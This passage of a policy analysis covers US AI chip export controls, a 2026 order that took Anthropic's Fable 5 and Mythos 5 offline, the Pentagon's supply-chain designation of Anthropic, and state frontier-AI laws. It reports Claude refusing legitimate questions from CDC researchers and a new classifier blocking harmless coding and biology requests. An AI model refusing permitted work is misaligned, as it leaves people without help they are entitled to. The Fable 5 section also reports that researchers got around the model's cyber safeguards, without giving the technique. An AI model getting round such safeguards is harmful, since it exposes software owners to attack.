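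A restricted company could still train a smaller model under the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. The rule would have covered that cluster, which had about 32 million TPP, but 757 chips would fall within the limit and could do the same work in about five months. The threshold stops a restricted company from renting a frontier training cluster in one place, but it still allows the company to train models like V3, which was among the best open-weight models when DeepSeek released it. Better algorithms will increase what can be trained within the limit every year.

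It's less clear whose computing power counts towards the 12 million. The threshold applies to the compute an operator provides to restricted companies, not to the size of its data centre, so an operator with 100,000 chips can rent them all to German carmakers without reaching it. Operators must add up their "linked" data centres, meaning sites connected so that they share work and copy data as a single system, so a company can't avoid the rule by spreading one cluster over two buildings.

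Lawyers disagree about whether an operator must also add together the computing power it rents to different restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site, each is below the threshold with 6.3 million TPP, but together they exceed it with 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the rule is unclear on this point. Katten describe the limit as applying to a single company and advise operators to track compute for each customer group. The rule refers to companies in the plural, so a cautious operator would count them together until BIS clarifies the rule.

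A restricted company might also rent 700 chips from each of several operators whose data centres are not connected. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. It would work much better for serving customers, since each cluster can answer its own users. The rule probably restricts Chinese companies' training abroad more than their sales of finished models.

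National Law Review identifies a larger gap. The new provision does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not been exported. The rule therefore restricts access to American chips in Kuala Lumpur but not to the same chips in Virginia, where American officials could inspect them more easily.

### The added countries and the Emirates

BIS requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because it considers the risk of smuggling from these countries too high. When it reviews an application, it looks at how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators. BIS can therefore put pressure on those governments as well as on the buyers, and it says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

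Recipients based in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement. Microsoft could send H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor would need one. The supplier to an American company must still send BIS a monthly report identifying the parties, the destination, and the number and type of chips (National Law Review, 2026). The rule on restricted customers also still applies, so an American cloud company in Malaysia could not use the exemption to rent thousands of chips to a Chinese developer.

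Law firms disagree about how the November rule treats the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the country among the new licence requirements, whereas Legal 500 say that the rule preserves favourable treatment it already had. The rule's summary names only the five other countries as additions. A change made in July 2026 explains most of the disagreement. BIS moved the Emirates out of two groups of restricted countries and into a group of trusted ones, but limited licence-free access to AI chips to approved recipients, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) and Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The November rule had to name the Emirates to keep the remaining licence requirement, because the country was no longer in the groups to which that requirement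 applies. A&O Shearman likewise read the rule as covering the Emirates only to the extent that the July rule already did. Approved recipients there still have to comply with the limit on compute for restricted companies.

### Factories and past rentals

Besides buying or renting chips, a Chinese company can design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. BIS tightened the rules on this in January 2025, after a processor made by TSMC turned up in a product from China's Huawei. Factories must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule removes some of the ways to do so. They also need a licence to ship an advanced AI chip to any destination if BIS does not recognise its designer as approved or authorised. This also affects designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised,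 so those without BIS approval will face immediate disruption.

The most contentious part of the document is its interpretation of an existing rule. Since October 2023, BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies took this to mean a Chinese buyer or recipient. BIS now claims that the rule always covered data centres where a Chinese entity remotely used more than half of the computing power. It has told companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

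Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deals "contestable". BIS had left the question unresolved for three years while the industry openly built data centres for Chinese customers, so a court might doubt that companies had fair warning. But the threat can be effective even if it would fail in court, because an operator that needs Nvidia's next chips has good reason to avoid a dispute with the agency that licenses them.

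### Chips that Washington approved and Beijing held up

While the US government was trying to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, it also agreed to let them buy some directly. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny export licenses for chips roughly comparable to the H200 and began reviewing applications case by case. Nvidia's newer B200 was still too fast to qualify.

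The January rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), set several conditions. For any given chip, a seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must not divert factory capacity from American customers to fill Chinese orders. The buyer must screen its own remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

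By 11 May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, but none had shipped. If each chip matched an H100, together they would equal about half the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 and nearly double what Chinese companies owned then. Those companies held a little over 5% of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The approvals were therefore a large concession on paper, and the Chinese government was a major reason they had no effect.

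China has been discouraging its companies from depending on American chips. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. In January 2026, it reported that the authorities had told customs agents to block H200s and technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Later that month, it reported that China had approved a first batch of H200s for a few large companies. Beijing has an interest in keeping demand for domestic chips high while letting its best developers have some foreign ones, and it can change the balance at any time.

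China also controls materials that chipmakers elsewhere need. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, then suspended most of the controls the following month under a trade truce. An American decision about chip exports can therefore become part of a negotiation over other goods.

### Smuggling and enforcement

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the number from court cases, advertisements and trade records. Even the median would be enough for several of the 10^26 FLOP training runs calculated earlier if one developer had all the chips, but many buyers share them.

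Prosecutors have caught some sellers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. On the same day, Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is harder to judge. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed, a former offshoot of a Chinese video game company, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology, and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Police in Singapore were investigating too. Megaspeed said that it complied with the law, and Nvidia said that it had found no evidence of diverted chips. An inspector could confirm that no servers were missing from a data centre without learning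 who was using them over the internet. The November rule tries to address this by making the supplier ask about users as well as locations.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people to check the answers that data centres give suppliers. In 2025 it had one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia. Its new rule adds monthly reports, customer records and licence applications to the agency's work. Suppliers, who profit from each sale, will do most of the initial checking. The presumption against suppliers who get no answers helps, but a false answer may be enough to avoid it.

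### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to put the controls into law, partly so that a president cannot relax them without Congress. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips directly, instead of treating a new customer as a "transfer" of the chip. The act would give the November rule a firmer legal basis and could also cover chips in American data centres.

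The Chip Security Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are, so that BIS could notice when servers sold to Malaysia appeared in China. Location checks would not show who was using a chip that had not moved. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales.

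Supporters often try to attach such measures to the defence bill, because Congress passes one every year, but the measures can still be dropped. In 2025 the Senate's version of the bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators removed it from the final bill in December. Negotiations over chip provisions in the next defence bill were still going on in late November 2026.

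### Do the controls hold back Chinese developers?

Chinese developers have said that export controls on chips limit them. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. China is the only country besides the United States with several developers near the frontier, but it has a small share of the world's AI compute, which fits his account.

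Chinese and American models are closer in capability than the two countries' stocks of chips would suggest. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were about four to eight months behind closed ones. This is an indirect measure of China's position, since many of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese.

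Neither figure measures the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. Chinese developers bought H800s legally for about seven months in 2023 and have rented chips abroad since. They can also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models. A lag of seven months could mean that the controls have failed, or that they have kept talented and well-funded companies from catching up. The chip shortage may do more damage in ways that tests of a single model don't measure, such as by limiting how many experiments a developer can run or how many customers it can serve.

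The main objection is that the controls help China in the long run. Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which gives those chipmakers money and practice. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang has a financial interest in selling there, but the argument may still be right. If Chinese chips became good enough to export, the United States would lose its influence over buyers in other countries too.

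Defenders of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022 and would have continued anyway. They say China is limited by its manufacturing. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines and have trouble getting high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia makes millions of advanced AI chips a year, but Jeffrey Kessler, then the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year.

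The disagreement depends on how quickly Chinese factories can improve and whether more orders would speed that up. Extra orders do little for a factory that can already sell everything it makes, but they matter more if the revenue pays for better machines several years later. The objection is therefore weaker against controls on manufacturing equipment, which slow the production of Chinese substitutes, than against controls on chips. Selling H200s would probably not have slowed Huawei much, because Beijing was prepared to keep them out to protect domestic demand.

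### American developers

None of these controls limits what an American developer may train at home. When OpenAI fills a data centre in Texas with Nvidia chips, nobody exports anything, so BIS has no licence to refuse. If anything, restrictions on foreign buyers leave more chips for American ones, and the January 2026 rule explicitly protects American buyers' place in the queue.

The November rule could affect an American developer that uses data centres abroad. If the developer served companies with Chinese parents from a cluster in Singapore, the cluster's operator might have to count that computing power towards the 12 million TPP. The developer could turn those customers away or serve them from the United States, and its training would continue as before. Because the control on model weights is also gone, the government would need another legal basis to restrict the model itself, as it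 did with Anthropic in June 2026.

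## Ordering a released model withdrawn

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order that made Anthropic take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The department lifted the controls 18 days later.

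### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public, with filters meant to stop people using it to attack computer systems. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates.

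| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, by midnight | Anthropic disables both models for every user |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
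| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with an added safeguard |

The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Americans could legally have kept using both. But the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company cut off everyone. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the order, points out that customers register with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. An American could also have passed the models' answers to a foreigner.

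The department attached conditions to the models' return. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter, listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

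### Two accounts of the danger

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) compares Anthropic's account with that of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable. He also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

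Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement on 12 June. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It also said that the weaknesses it had seen Fable 5 identify were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick.

Anthropic later tested this claim and reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same weaknesses. In one case in the Amazon report, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. These results suggest that the examples in the report gave attackers nothing new, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a product to defend. The tests also don't show what a determined attacker could have done with the technique on harder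 targets.

The two sides also disagreed about how serious a flaw must be to justify a recall. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model that resists every such trick, so requiring a recall over one narrow bypass would stop all new releases. The best reply draws on Anthropic's description of Mythos 5, which it says finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities, so a small hole in them could be more worrying than the same hole in a weaker model's safeguards.

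Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that doesn't cover other bypasses. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tried the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers disagreed with the part of the department that had treated the safeguards as inadequate.

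The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to an older model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days of the model's return that it restricted coding tasks and censored basic questions about biology.

### The legal basis of the letter

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses it. The letter was an "is informed" letter, like the one BIS used against Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. Anthropic could apply for a licence but had to stop until BIS granted one, so on the first day the letter had the same effect as a ban.

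The department cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS control exports that would support the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to foreign nationals in general, so it covered programmers at a French bank as well as Russian intelligence officers. The department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

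The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the export regulations. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It suits a new AI model better because it isn't limited to a list of countries. But it still applies only to exports, so the department also has to show that letting someone use Fable 5 exports something.

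### Whether answering a prompt is an export

An ordinary export involves sending or taking an item out of the United States. The law also recognises deemed exports. For example, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague in the same office is deemed to have exported it to China. The department relied on both kinds.

Rozenshtein separates three things that it might have been trying to control.

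The model weights fit most easily into export law, because giving them to a foreign employee probably counts as releasing the technology. But Fable 5 customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect some of Anthropic's staff but not its ordinary users. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might exclude researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

The department could instead treat dangerous answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for attacking computers is controlled. On this theory, an answer that helped someone build such software could be an export. The department did not make this argument in the letter, where it named the two models but no particular answers or controlled items. Most people do not ask Fable 5 for such help, so blocking every foreign user would be justified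 only if the safeguards could not reliably stop dangerous answers.

The order targeted access to the running model, where its legal basis is weakest. A user types a question and receives text without seeing the weights or code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release. BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, a gap the Remote Access Security Act is meant to close.

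The government's best answer is distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't turn a program into controlled source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should turn a chat into a release of the model.

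Anthropic might also have used an exception for published software, since it had offered Fable 5 to the whole world. But it would be hard for Anthropic to claim that it had published the model to users while also making its best argument, that users never receive the model.

Writing on 15 June, the day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein had to guess which law the department had used. He called the authority plausible and the facts murky. The Harvard Law Review essay, which came out after the letter was published, finds the legal basis "novel and uncertain". Its objections are strong for customers inside the United States, where the department has to show a release, but weaker for Anthropic employees who handle the weights. A court might have upheld the order for those employees and struck it down for nearly everyone else.

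Sanctions law could not easily have replaced export law. The Treasury Department already bars some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers more kinds of transaction than export law does. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from that act, and the exclusion might protect a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

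### The missing control on model weights

BIS could also control a model by putting it in a category on its list of restricted items. The AI Diffusion Rule had created such a category for model weights. Harvard Law Review writes that BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025, while Rozenshtein says President Trump did so immediately on returning to office. Both dates are too early, because BIS announced the rescission in May 2025 but did not formally remove the rule until November 2026.

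The category for model weights therefore still formally existed in June 2026. The department could have tried to revive it by reversing its announcement of a year earlier, but the category would have covered only copies of the weights, not conversations with the model. Since November the department has no longer had this option, so to control a frontier model under export law it must write a new rule or send another letter to a single company.

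### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to request an injunction against its enforcement. Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export statute and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

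The department lifted the controls a week later. No ruling, dismissal or withdrawal in *Legion Legaltech v. United States* appears to have been publicly reported. Courts usually decline to rule on orders that no longer have effect, though Legion could point to Lutnick's warning that the controls might return.

### Losing the government as a customer

The government had already tried to make Anthropic change its behaviour in early 2026, that time by threatening to stop buying from it. A government can use its own purchasing to press a supplier without claiming any power over what the supplier sells to others.

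American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI would make possible.

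Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because its models ran on the government's systems, where it could not see what officials typed or switch the models off. The dispute was therefore about what a contract should say and whether a supplier may refuse to agree to a lawful military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department.

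Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a "supply-chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which recounts this history, notes that the threats were contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

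On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and other agencies followed over the next few days. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes.

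Both his announcement and the president's directive went beyond what the law allowed. The first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, but it doesn't let him exclude the supplier from other agencies or order contractors to boycott it. In court, the Justice Department accepted that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

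### Conflicting rulings on the designation

Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts because each statute has its own route to review. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in late March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before they acted. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires a risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after the public announcements. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was still negotiating the contract on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, and told Anthropic's chief executive that day that they were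 "very close".

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, allows a supplier to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of being notified (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In April that court refused to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one.

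The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, might manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority concluded that the act applied even if Anthropic intended no harm, because the company's training of Claude could limit what the military did with it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the act as requiring malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

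The courts also disagreed about the facts. The appeals court gave weight to Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. Judge Lin found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem. She viewed the designation as retaliation for public criticism. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court saw "no causal connection" between the two and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks.

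Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a reasonable case for the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the department could do, but it doesn't justify telling a contractor's accountants to stop using Claude.

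MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that its ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards. OpenAI's example suggests that the Pentagon will accept some limits. In July OpenAI said that its defence contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon may object less to such limits than to letting the supplier interpret them.

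Both rulings were still in force in early December. The California injunction blocks the designation under the first statute and the related action by other agencies. The designation under the 2018 act stands, so the Department of War can tell contractors to remove Anthropic's products from work they do for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have answered yet. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

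### The two routes compared

| | Export-control order | Supply-chain designation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Models offline within seven hours | Some agencies stopped within hours; the Department of War allowed about six months |
| Legal footing | Doubtful for most users, and no known court ruling | Unlawful under one statute, upheld under another |
| Court review | One known suit, by a customer, with no known outcome | First relief in about four weeks; main rulings after six to seven months |
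| Developer's response | Withdrew both models, added a safeguard and accepted conditions | Kept both restrictions and sued |

The difference in Anthropic's response has a commercial explanation. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of what Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon annually for computing power. Because of the 12 June order, Anthropic lost every customer for its two best models. The designation could also have been very costly if all military contractors had obeyed Hegseth's announcement, but Judge Lin suspended it within a month.

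The government's demands also differed between the two cases. Anthropic could satisfy the Commerce Department with an engineering change it was willing to make, while the Department of War wanted it to abandon limits that the company regarded as part of its purpose. The two cases therefore don't prove that losing customers is always more effective than losing contracts at making a developer comply.

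The export order's short duration also protected it from the courts. In Anthropic's lawsuit, Judge Lin first ruled about four weeks after the announcement it challenged, which is fast for a federal court, but the June order lasted less than three weeks. Congress has exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. A developer may also prefer to negotiate with the officials who can restore access to its product.

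### The reach of a future order

The June order showed that the US government can get a frontier model taken off the world market in an evening, without a new law, a hearing or published evidence. It could do this because Anthropic is an American company and kept the weights on servers it controlled. The order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models inside the company, or the company from training a successor.

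A similar order might not force a full withdrawal again. Export law gave the department no power to stop American citizens at home from using Fable 5. They lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. A developer that had already checked its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans and cut off only foreigners. If a model were dangerous enough to justify withdrawing it from everyone, the government would need some other power to do so.

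It is also unclear what would trigger another order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Without published criteria, outsiders can't easily rule out that the Commerce Department acted out of hostility, though this evidence doesn't prove it. After the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But R Street Institute points out that an executive order Trump had signed on 2 June ruled out requiring developers to get such approval.

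The possibility of an order may also influence developers that haven't received one. In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company didn't consider the process quite optimal. OpenAI may have agreed for its own reasons, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor that, by Sacks's account, refused a similar request.

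## Requiring disclosure, audit or permission in the United States

No American statute lets an official approve or refuse a frontier model before its release, which helps explain why the Commerce Department turned to export law in June 2026. The federal government has mostly asked developers for promises. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers publish safety plans and report serious accidents.

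### From promise to licence

The weakest instrument is a voluntary commitment, which nobody can enforce in court. A law can require the developer to publish a safety plan, which explains how it looks for dangers and what it does about them, and to tell officials when something goes wrong. It can also require an independent audit, in which an outsider checks whether the developer follows its plan. In all these cases the developer still decides whether to release the model.

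The two strongest instruments, a power to block and licensing, take the decision to release away from the developer. With a power to block, officials can stop a release, but the developer may go ahead if they do nothing. Under licensing, the developer must wait for their approval. The difference matters most when officials are slow or short of staff.

The three state laws share a template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois penalties and dates below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

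| Place on the scale | Instrument | Who is covered | Duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitment | Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | Give the government early access to a model | None | None | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| Voluntary commitment | White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, outside auditor, board oversight | None | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |
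| Safety plan and incident report | California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish a plan and a report on each new model; report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| Safety plan and incident report | New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same | Nearly the same, with faster incident reports | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
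| Independent audit | Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same | The above, plus a yearly audit | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Support for audits | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | A process for validating auditors | None reported | None reported | Signed October 2026 |
| Power to block | None | | | | | |
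| Licence | None | | | | | |

### Pre-release testing and GPT-5.6

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a federal testing scheme. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to measure how well models can attack computer systems, and its director decides which are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The definition depends only on cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

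An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off a first signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Under the final text, nothing in the testing section authorises a mandatory licence or other clearance for new models. This stops officials from basing a licence on the order, but it does not limit their powers under other laws, and the order gives developers no right to enforce it in court.

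OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test of how voluntary the framework would be. OpenAI limited the model's launch in late June, before the framework existed, as officials had until early August to design it. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays a report by The Information. After OpenAI shared its plans with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to proceed without approval from more agencies.

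OpenAI had no legal duty to obey. It said it accepted the limit as the best way to reach a wide release within weeks, but that such government access shouldn't become the long-term default. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. OpenAI delayed a launch it had been ready to make and named the government's request as the reason, which is good evidence that officials changed its conduct. It is weaker evidence about the scheme itself, because the delay came two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

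Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's cyber office later declined to produce the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

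Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help people train models to pass or evade it. That doesn't explain why the public can't learn which companies take part. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process productive. Without seeing any results, outsiders can't tell whether the review led OpenAI to change the model.

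The Commerce Department also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 CAISI had voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A developer may still release a model that fails an assessment.

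### The White House Accord

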